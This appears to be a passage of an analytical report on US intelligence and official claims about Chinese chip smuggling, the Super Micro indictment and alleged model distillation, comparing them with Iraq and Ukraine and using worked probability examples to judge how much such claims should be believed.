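The spying allegation became public on 29 October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target Of China Spy Plot* (2026), surveillance of Alice Huang had revealed a close association with Jensen Huang. A week later, Moon (2026), in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, relayed a report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited her.

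Photographs provide independent evidence that the two knew each other. A software company posted some from a Taipei bar in 2024, and the press took others outside a restaurant there in 2025. The photographs cannot show that she reported to an intelligence service, and the public has only the officials' word for that. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cited a source who said she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials, but this is weak support because she had spent much of her career in mainland China.

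Even the word "recruited" is ambiguous. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who studies Chinese intelligence, said the ministry is skilled at using commercial cover and sometimes does not tell people they are working for it, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the New York Times' reporting. Information from Alice Huang could therefore have reached the ministry without her knowing. She had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

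The spying allegation is also weak evidence of chip smuggling, since a person can report to an intelligence service while running a lawful cloud business, and a smuggler need not be a spy. Proof that she had worked for the ministry would make the old suspicions about Megaspeed more plausible, but it would not show that the company's chips went to China.

Strider's analysis has a similar gap. The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) reports that the money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. Strider also found extensive links between the family's companies and state-owned contractors that supply the Chinese military, though most were indirect. Indirect links to a defence contractor are easy to find in a country where the state invests in so many technology companies.

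The leak probably harmed the American agencies. Once newspapers had reported the surveillance, the ministry could work out roughly when the Americans had been watching and which of its contacts they might have seen. Officials who clear a formal release are supposed to remove such details, but a person who leaks decides alone what to include.

The accusation had consequences before anyone could test it. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked Huang to explain his dealings with her. He was still chief executive when Moon wrote on 7 November, but by 23 November The Hitavada was calling him Nvidia's "former chief executive". His departure does not confirm the intelligence, because publicity alone can make the head of a listed company a liability. The reports had also described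 him as the target of the alleged operation, not as someone who helped it.

### What Trump was told

The first reports also said that Trump had known of the suspicions and "chose to do nothing in response" (Shanklin, 2026, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*). Trump says nobody ever told him she might be a spy.

The fuller accounts in other outlets come from The New York Times. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*, the Times reported that Trump received intelligence about her and Jensen Huang in May 2026, shortly before he travelled to Beijing. People with knowledge of American intelligence later told the Times that he had been warned at least twice that she was reporting to Chinese intelligence. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) repeats that account from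 the Daily Beast. The number of outlets repeating the story doesn't show how well supported it is, because they all depend on the same few people.

If officials did brief the president, there is probably a written record, such as a briefing paper or meeting notes. Trump could declassify it at any time, but it might contradict him. Congress could ask to see it in private.

The lack of public action also has several possible explanations. Trump may have thought the intelligence was weak, or may not have wanted a scandal about a close ally just before a summit. The agencies may have preferred to keep watching her. The leaks look genuine rather than planted, because a White House would be unlikely to arrange a story in which the president ignores a warning about a spy.

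### The reported Ministry of State Security unit

On 21 November the New York Times reported that the ministry had been running a campaign for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, was reportedly helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, and collecting intelligence on the chip industry. According to Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, the reporters, Chris Buckley and Julian Barnes, interviewed serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

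Sources in several countries are stronger evidence than sources in one, but they may still have been describing the same intelligence, because allied services share what they collect. The American claims in 2003 about Iraq's mobile laboratories rested mainly on one informant, Curveball, whose reports reached the United States through German intelligence.

Some public evidence supports this claim. According to 陳's summary, Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal in April about deepening an "anti-blockade" struggle and mastering key technologies that China could not obtain by asking or buying. The article shows that Chen, the intelligence minister, has made foreign technology a priority, but it does not prove that his officers smuggle anything. Intelligence services routinely collect information about industries. Moving banned servers through Malaysia would be far more direct involvement, but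 the report put both under one campaign. China has called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

### Earlier claims about DeepSeek's chips

American officials began making claims about DeepSeek's chips in early 2025, after its R1 model alarmed investors. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators at his confirmation hearing that January that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around export controls. In June an unnamed senior official said DeepSeek had large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. In February 2026 another unnamed official said DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but would not say how the government got this information.

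In response to the June claim, Nvidia said that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls, and Chinese companies could buy it until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. A large stock of Nvidia chips at DeepSeek would therefore not prove smuggling by itself. An accuser would also have to show which chips they were and when they arrived.

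The statements were also about different chips, so someone could reasonably doubt the H100 claim and accept the later one about Blackwell, or the reverse. In public argument, people tended to combine them into a general belief that DeepSeek had cheated. The officials did not name a supplier or shipment in any of the statements, whereas an indictment has to be more specific.

### The Super Micro indictment

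On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in sales at its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though they were for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment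 to China. The defendants and Company-1 also produced false documents so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many news reports have since given that figure as the value of the smuggled goods, but prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. They evidently believe that much more went at other times, and the headline of their press release refers to diverting "billions of dollars' worth".

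To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical copies that did not work. They used the dummies to pass an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker loosened serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies. Security cameras filmed the two brokers, and the department published the pictures. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a guide to the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

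These allegations weaken one of the better arguments in Megaspeed's favour, though they do not make it guilty. In 2025, Nvidia's main answer to suspicions about Megaspeed was that Nvidia staff had visited the company and seen nothing wrong. If the New York prosecutors are right, smugglers elsewhere in the region were preparing for such visits. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels learns little unless somebody also switches the machines on.

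### The case so far

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

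Sun's plea makes it very likely that the diversion took place, because he admitted to a crime that could bring a long sentence. The plea is much weaker evidence about Liaw, because defendants who make deals often hope for leniency, and Liaw's lawyers can raise that if Sun testifies.

The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence. Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company published few details of the inquiry. An internal inquiry in 2024 had looked at 11 export transactions and found no attempt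 to evade the controls, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running at the time.

Taiwan brought a separate prosecution under its own laws. In August 2026 prosecutors there indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes the report. In July, Taiwanese investigators had detained Super Micro employees for questioning. The American and Taiwanese authorities may have exchanged evidence, so the two cases may not be wholly independent, but Taiwan's prosecutors have to satisfy their own courts, a test the September advisory on distillation did not face.

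### Filling in the names

American prosecutors usually avoid naming people and companies they have not charged, because those not charged would have no chance to answer in court. Anonymous sources supplied the names within two months. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme, and that Alibaba was among the final customers. The Star carried the story as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

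Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the claim. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Quartz (2026) noted that American authorities had not publicly accused either company.

The report may well be correct. The people who spoke to Bloomberg evidently knew the case, and it is hard to hide the identity of a company that spent $2.5 billion on servers. But the names have not been through the process that makes the indictment credible, and readers who have seen the warehouse pictures may trust the claim about Alibaba as much as the indictment itself. They may also give the claim about Moonshot too much credit because Kratsios mentioned Thailand too, but he was writing about GB300 chips, and the indictment specifies the B200, H100 and H200.

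### How much an indictment can establish

An indictment is still only an accusation. A grand jury approves it after hearing the prosecution's side, and the Justice Department notes in its press release that the defendants are presumed innocent. But prosecutors have to say who did what and when, knowing that defence lawyers will check the evidence for mistakes. A false claim about a shipment can lose them the case. By contrast, nobody can cross-examine the officials who talked to reporters about Alice Huang, and if they were wrong they may never have to admit it.

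For this reason prosecutors also avoid claims they do not need. To convict someone of breaking export controls, they have to prove that the defendant knowingly helped send restricted goods to China without a licence, but not who wanted the goods there. The department's summary of the Super Micro case describes brokers and customers in China but attributes nothing to the Chinese state, and the defendants' alleged motive was sales. In another American case, reported by Fortune (2026), a marketing executive in New York allegedly told his partner on WeChat that moving Nvidia chips to China was "lucrative".

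This does not rule out Beijing's involvement. If Joske is right about commercial cover, a scheme that the ministry had encouraged might look like any other profitable smuggling business, even to some of the people running it. The indictments are consistent with the report about Chen's working group but do not corroborate it.

Military use is just as hard to establish in this way. The Justice Department says that the United States restricts these chips because they could contribute to another country's military potential, but a prosecutor need not prove that any army used a particular server. The most relevant public evidence comes from Chinese procurement records. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the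 defence industry. A university with such ties may use its chips for weapons research or for civilian work.

Court cases also give a poor idea of the total. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions, but investigators find only some of the smugglers and can arrest only those within reach. Public records are easy to check but badly incomplete. In three years of trade data, C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and wrote that its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Prosecutors say that one network moved nearly 40 times that value in about three weeks.

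## Why some published claims held up and others did not

The American and British governments were wrong about Iraq's weapons and right about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although they relied on largely the same intelligence agencies. The two episodes differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. The table compares them with the newer claims about Chinese AI firms and smuggled chips.

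| | Iraq, 2002–03 | Ukraine, 2021–22 | Official accusations against Chinese AI firms, 2026 | Unnamed officials on chip smuggling, 2025–26 | Super Micro indictment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Hidden stocks and production | Troop movements, plans and a decision | Past acts: copying models, using banned chips | Past acts, and secret ties to Chinese intelligence | Past acts: diverting servers |
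| Purpose | Win support for action against Iraq | Deter Russia, spoil its pretexts, rally allies | Put pressure on Chinese firms, alert American ones | Unclear | Convict three men |
| Caveats kept | Few | Some | "Likely", on side claims only | Some about Megaspeed, few elsewhere | Presumption of innocence |
| Dissents shown | None in Britain; in America, without the agencies' names | None | None | None | Defence lawyers can reply in court |
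| Could outsiders check? | Barely, before inspectors returned | Troops, yes; plans, no | In part, mainly the American AI firms | Trade records, yes; final destination, no | Yes, at trial |
| When events tested it | After the invasion, over more than a year | Within three months | No date in sight | No date in sight | One guilty plea so far; trial due in March 2027 |
| Cost if wrong | A war begun on false grounds | Panic, economic damage, lost credibility | Unjust sanctions, worse relations with China | Ruined reputations | Wrongful imprisonment |
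| Result so far | No stocks | Invasion came; Kyiv did not fall | Unsettled | Unsettled | One defendant has admitted guilt |

The rows on checking and timing explain more than the rows on caveats and dissents. Neither government published a dissent about Ukraine, and the main warning was still right. Restoring every caveat to the papers on Iraq would have made readers less certain, but the agencies' central judgement would still have been false.

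### Troops, stockpiles and training runs

The claims about Ukraine were easier to check than the claims about Iraq. Commercial satellites could photograph the Russian troops on the border, and anyone could then see whether Russia invaded. In Iraq, an inspector who found an empty bunker could conclude either that the country had no banned weapons or that it had moved them, and the dispute ended only when American troops controlled the whole country.

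This difference probably affected the agencies' own work too. Spies and intercepts could pick up Russia's plan because it existed. Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons in 2002, so there were no orders about them to intercept. Instead, the agencies collected evidence that Iraq had bought goods with more than one possible use, and informants' accounts of what everyone around them assumed. Honest analysts can easily mistake such material for evidence of a hidden programme.

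Officials may also be more careful about making claims that will soon be tested. Jon Finer, who helped run the Ukraine campaign, later said of publishing intelligence that "you've got to be right", because a false alarm would make the next warning much harder to use. ASPI quotes him in its account of the American rules, which require published intelligence to be accurate and based on verifiable reporting. But the fear of being proved wrong restrains only officials who have doubts, and Bush and Blair expected searchers to find the weapons.

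A secret training run is more like a hidden stockpile than a troop build-up. Neither a satellite picture of a data centre nor the finished model reliably shows what data was used in training. The invasion of Ukraine publicly confirmed the warnings about it, but no similar event will reveal what data a model was trained on.

### Starting a war and preventing one

Whether a government wants to start a war or prevent one does not reliably predict whether its claims are true. Adlai Stevenson's photographs from Cuba were genuine, and he used them to defend a naval blockade that might have led to nuclear war. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify bombing Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin discotheque, one of Dylan and Maguire's examples. A Berlin court found in 2001 that Libyan agents had planned the attack. In early 2022, American officials who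 were trying to prevent a war wrongly warned that Kyiv could fall within days.

The reason for publishing intelligence can still distort what the public reads. The main mistake about Iraq was already in the secret assessments, but officials' desire to win support affected which judgements they published and how firmly they worded them. Officials who want to prevent a war have a similar reason to sound certain, since a heavily qualified warning may not persuade anyone. Officials had better evidence about Ukraine, so dropping a qualification did less harm.

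The purpose of publishing a claim is a much better guide to how much harm a mistake will do. If Russia had not invaded, the warnings would have hurt Ukraine's economy needlessly and American agencies would have faced ridicule. The mistake about Iraq helped to start a war that killed well over 100,000 people.

The strength of evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. A 75% chance that a claim is true may be enough to justify sending anti-tank missiles to a threatened country, which can store them if no attack comes. It would be a reckless basis for an invasion, because there would be a 25% chance that the reason for the war was false.

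### How far a claim should move a sceptic

A sceptic who cannot see the evidence can still learn something from a government's decision to publish a claim. The less likely the government would have been to publish the claim if it were false, the more the sceptic can learn.

Suppose a government has 200 claims it could publish and half are true, so a listener starts out 50% confident in each. If the government publishes 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, it will publish 90 true claims and 30 false ones, and the listener should be 75% confident in a published claim. If it publishes 80% of the false claims instead, it will publish 90 true claims and 80 false ones, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 53%.

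The same calculation works with odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. The listener multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two publication probabilities. In the first case that gives 1 × 0.9/0.3, or 3:1. Independent evidence that is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false would raise the odds to 30:1, a probability of about 97%. For the less careful government, the same evidence would raise the odds from 1.125:1 to 11.25:1, or about 92%.

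| Chance of publishing if true | Chance of publishing if false | Belief after publication | Belief after independent evidence too | Belief if the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 97% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 92% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 97% | 44% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government's reputation matters most when outsiders have no other evidence. The two governments in the first two rows are 22 percentage points apart before the independent evidence arrives and about five points apart afterwards. In January 2022, belief in the warnings about Ukraine depended heavily on trust in the US government, but by late February people could believe them without that trust.

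A government that does not lie can still be likely to publish false claims, because it can be honestly mistaken. In 2002, the British and American governments would probably have accused Iraq of having chemical weapons whether or not it had them, because they believed it did and the evidence reaching them would have looked much the same either way. Even a listener who was sure that Blair was sincere should have asked how his agencies could have known whether Iraq had the weapons.

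Detail can make a false claim less likely, because each date, place or name could expose a mistake. Raw intelligence helps for the same reason, but only when it would look different if the claim were false. Colin Powell's photograph of a truck beside a bunker was real, but Iraq would also have parked a truck there to fight fires. In June 2019 the American military released a surveillance video to support its claim that Iran had attacked oil tankers. The video appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a ship. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, even allies questioned it because the images were open to interpretation.

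Listeners can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If a second agency repeats a claim from the same source, someone who multiplies by three again will reach nine to one, or 90%, without having learned anything. The second agency's report should raise the odds only if that agency has its own evidence or could have caught the first agency's mistake.

Failure to find evidence should also lower confidence in a claim. Suppose a listener is 75% sure that Iraq has weapons, and a round of inspections is half as likely to find nothing if the weapons exist as if they do not. One fruitless round should reduce the listener's belief to 60%, and a second, equally informative round should reduce it to 43%. Officials who assumed that Iraq was hiding everything well expected inspectors to find nothing whether or not the weapons existed, so fruitless inspections could not change their minds.

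Private companies now supply some of the outside evidence. In *Information Disclosure*, a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Lin-Greenberg notes that commercial satellite images confirmed an attack on Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and contradicted some of President Trump's claims about North Korea. He argues that such images can sway the public as much as a government's own images can.

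To test this, he surveyed 2,067 Americans in January 2020. They read that the president had accused a rival country of speeding up its nuclear weapons programme, and then that the CIA, a satellite company or a think tank had released images that either supported or contradicted him. Respondents rated American intelligence agencies as more capable than a commercial firm (3.77 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) but also as more politicised (3.16 against 2.89 on a four-point scale). In the terms of the example, they seem to have thought the agencies were better at finding the truth but more likely to publish for political reasons.

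### Why governments withhold true intelligence

The last column of the table matters because governments often withhold information that would help their case. If a government published nearly every true accusation, its silence would be good evidence that an accusation was false. If a government publishes only three in ten true claims and one in ten false ones, its published claims are as believable as the first government's, but its silence is very weak evidence that a claim is false.

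In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson attribute this reluctance to a "disclosure dilemma". A government gains "incrimination benefits" when it exposes another for breaking international rules. But publication also lets the other side adapt by changing its codes, moving a factory or arresting an informant, and the resulting losses are "adaptation costs". A dilemma exists only when a government faces both. If the target already knows about the satellite, or cannot afford to move the factory underground, the government loses little by publishing.

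In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help to organise a joint response, but they withheld it. In the 1990s the United States helped to set up and pay for the tribunal on war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, yet refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. Disclosure worked over Cuba, but a CIA memo of March 1963 complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

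One compromise is to remove the sensitive details and publish only the conclusion, as American officials mostly did with Ukraine and Moonshot. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. First, a disclosure is often useful because of its details. Peacekeepers told only that someone broke a ceasefire, for example, cannot confirm it or look for more evidence. Second, the government releasing the conclusion nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so listeners suspect manipulation. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had conducted nuclear tests with an explosive yield but gave no details. Moscow called the claim "absolutely groundless", and outsiders could not tell which was right.

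Sharing the details only with close allies is not enough when many governments have to agree. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a secret nuclear site, but it may also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

A government may have reasons to withhold evidence even when the evidence itself would be safe to publish. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson model this choice with three states. The first breaks a rule, and only the second, which enforces the rules, sees it. The enforcer decides whether to reveal the violation, and the third state then decides whether to break the rule too. After a disclosure, it may do so because cheating now looks common or because the cheater has become a threat. The enforcer therefore does best to reveal the violation when it can force the cheater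 to stop, and to keep quiet when it cannot and others might follow. Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American records on nuclear weapons. Lin-Greenberg cites Israel's weapons as an example of what Washington hid and Brazil's programme as one of what it disclosed.

Governments may even withhold reassuring intelligence. Before the 1960 election, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more and better missiles than the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes showing that it did not, but he would not reveal them, and the public kept worrying about a "missile gap".

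### Private vetting by an international body

Carnegie and Carson propose that a government give the sensitive details in secret to an international organisation, whose experts compare them with other evidence and then publish a conclusion without the details. They compare such an organisation to a bank vault. It must be able to keep secrets, and other countries must believe it has the expertise and neutrality to reject a bad claim. It does not need perfect security. An official at one organisation told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but it still kept everyone else out.

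The evidence from nuclear inspections is encouraging. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control, despite the risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. Inspectors risk looking like an instrument of whichever country supplies the most intelligence.

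Private vetting exposed one mistake about Iraq. The United States gave the IAEA documents on uranium from Niger, and the inspectors found that they were forged. They announced their finding, but an international body cannot make a government change its policy, and the invasion went ahead less than two weeks later.

An international body that vets intelligence claims also sees only what governments choose to share. Its member states are unlikely to let it run its own spies, since it might use them against any of its members. Carnegie and Carson expect countries to inform on their rivals and protect their friends, and outsiders can't tell what governments have held back. A vetted claim may therefore be true but still mislead because of what was left out.

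### Safeguards and their costs

Governments could also improve their own publications, most simply by including dissents and confidence levels with the main judgement. This would have helped most with the aluminium tubes. Officials objected in that case that a dissent can confirm a cover story, and that objection could be sound in others. Readers may also misunderstand the analysts' vocabulary, which Harrington says confuses even its most dedicated users. Hostile governments can quote any doubt as an admission that the claim is false.

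Philip Flood, who led a 2004 inquiry into Australia's intelligence agencies, worried that analysts would become more risk-averse if they expected the public to read their work. An agency that hedges every judgment avoids embarrassment but is of little use to ministers. One answer is to write the secret assessment first and have a separate group prepare the public version, though much can change between the two, as happened with the British dossier.

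Independent review before release would address that problem. Reviewers would compare the secret assessment with the draft statement and ask whether someone who had read only the statement would be surprised by the assessment. They would have caught "beyond doubt" in Blair's foreword. But somebody has to choose the reviewers and give them access. The JIC was supposed to protect the dossier's integrity but ended up lending its name to it, and the contractors who endorsed the CIA's view of the tubes had seen only the CIA's side. Reviewers would need access to the dissenters and the authority to say publicly if they refuse to endorse a text.

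Review also takes time, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A warning about an attack expected within days cannot wait a month, but a small standing panel with security clearance could probably review a short statement in a day or two. A case for war can usually wait longer. The British and American drafters had three weeks because their own governments and legislatures set that deadline.

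Dudding suggests that Congress could order the declassification of specific documents, and that journalists should ask for the documents a president has not released and tell readers that the release was selective. But members of Congress have partisan motives of their own, and reporters can ask only for documents they suspect exist. Dudding also cites research showing that people tend to keep a false belief that suits their politics even after a correction. If that is right, a review before publication is more useful than a much fuller account a year later.

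A third reform would score claims afterwards. Each public judgement would come with a probability and a date, and an independent office would later record what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so the method penalises confident mistakes heavily. Over many forecasts, listeners could use the record to estimate how often a government publishes false claims, instead of relying on their memories of Iraq.

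The most important claims are the hardest to score. A warning may prevent the event it predicts, and an accusation about the past may never be settled. Officials could also protect their record by publishing only safe or vague statements. There are few big claims, and a good average on troop movements would be weak evidence for a claim about a secret laboratory. Scoring would still have been useful over Ukraine because it would have marked the prediction of an invasion as correct, the prediction that Kyiv would fall quickly as wrong and the claim about a fake video as unresolved. That is a fairer record than the campaign's critics or admirers usually give.

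### The same test for the AI claims

A government with good sources would probably have accused Moonshot of distillation if the accusation was true, but it might also have done so if Moonshot had copied little or nothing. Michael Kratsios had a political reason to make the accusation and gave almost no detail that could prove him wrong, so his post should make a sceptic only slightly more confident that it was true. The more specific September advisory deserved somewhat more weight, despite its mistakes about model names.

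Outsiders have to estimate how much distillation from American models contributed to Moonshot's K3. After looking at the model's performance, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Kimi K3*, an article for his newsletter Interconnects, that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought Moonshot was good at the known parts of the work, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, called the model "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*. He also thought Moonshot was closer to the leading American companies in the later stages of training than in the first.

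These two opinions differ in emphasis but are compatible, and both fit the idea that Moonshot used some answers from American models late in training. Neither is strong enough to count as the tenfold evidence in the worked example. A company that was good at late-stage training might produce a similar model without them, and Lambert and Mowshowitz were judging the finished model rather than records of how Moonshot made it.

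Outsiders can add even less evidence about the GB300 chips in Thailand, but that accusation would be easier to settle. If Kratsios named the supplier or the data centre, reporters and the Thai authorities could investigate. The Super Micro prosecutors were unlikely to publish a false claim because they expected to defend it in court.

Distillation would be a good subject for private vetting because it involves both kinds of secret that Carnegie and Carson studied. The American government may have intercepted messages that it cannot publish, and Anthropic has customer records that it would not want competitors to see. The World Trade Organization already handles confidential business data in trade disputes, and the IAEA handles intelligence, but no international body handles both kinds of secret for AI. Moonshot would also have to open its training records before anyone could establish how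 much Claude's answers had helped.

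## How published claims about rival AI could support escalation or restraint

An accusation that a Chinese company used smuggled chips can sound like a warning of attack, but such a warning depends on four claims: the rival has banned chips, it can train a given model with them, that model is dangerous, and the rival intends to use it to do harm. Invoices and shipping records can prove the first. The second depends on how many chips the rival can run together and for how long, and the third on what the finished model does in tests. The fourth requires evidence of plans, orders or private conversations, which foreigners rarely obtain.

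The aluminium tubes show how such an argument can fail. Iraq had ordered them, but the CIA was wrong about their purpose, and officials then cited them as a reason to fear a nuclear-armed Iraq.

### Evidence for one claim, offered for another

People often use evidence that a company evaded export controls to support the claim that it helps its country's military. The senior official who said in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to get chips through shell companies also told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) repeats both accusations in one sentence. Either could be true without the other, since a company can evade export controls to build a chatbot or help an army with chips it bought legally. But a reader who believes the accusation about shell companies will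 probably find the one about the military easier to believe.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee published a report that starts from the September advisory on distillation and finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. It then argues that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous and that Beijing is spreading them to make other countries dependent on China. The report also shifts the blame from companies to the Chinese government. The NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused six companies and judged only that the government was "likely" aware, but the committees write in their foreword that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence for this claim.

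The committees' best evidence of danger is a test of one model's abilities, which has little to do with chips or copying. They report that in September an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company the advisory calls Z.AI, and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did this about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had considered too dangerous to release. Other laboratories can repeat such a test because the Zhipu model is public.

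The committees also mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins support the claim that such models can do harm, but not that the Chinese government intended the harm. Most of what the committees wrote about Beijing's aims concerns market share and dependence rather than attacks.

Each step in such a chain adds doubt. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a company has banned chips, and gives each of the three later claims a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that the whole story is true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 31%. A listener who is as sure of the whole story as of the first claim would be about three times as confident as they should be. These numbers are invented, and a low probability is not a reason to relax, because China could also build a dangerous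 model with legal chips.

### How much computing the chips could do

Anyone can roughly check the second claim with arithmetic. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the utilisation (the share of that speed developers get in practice), times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers have often used for training. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so 10,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁵ and 140,000 perform about 4 × 10²⁶.

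Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives figures for comparison. K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot first trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so K2 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand H100s could do in 86 days.

The figure of 140,000 chips is the median estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, for chips smuggled into China in 2024. Its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit in which a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

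| Chips | Where the number comes from | Operations in 90 days | Equivalent runs the size of K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | CNAS, low estimate for 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 140,000 | CNAS, median for 2024 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| 282,000 | Epoch AI, publicly alleged cases, 2024–25 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 290 |
| 290,000 | Epoch AI, low estimate to end of 2025 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 300 |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, median | 2 × 10²⁷ | 690 |
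| 1.6 million | Epoch AI, high estimate | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,700 |

CNAS counted chips of every kind, including slower ones, so the first two rows are somewhat too high.

Any of these totals would be enough to train a model like K2, and so would far fewer chips. C4ADS documented $13.4 million worth of diverted shipments, which at $25,000 per chip equals only about 540 H100s, but even those could have trained K2 in a little over five months. Moonshot trained it on H800s, which Chinese firms could once buy legally. Proof of smuggling therefore adds almost nothing to the case that China can build a model of that size.

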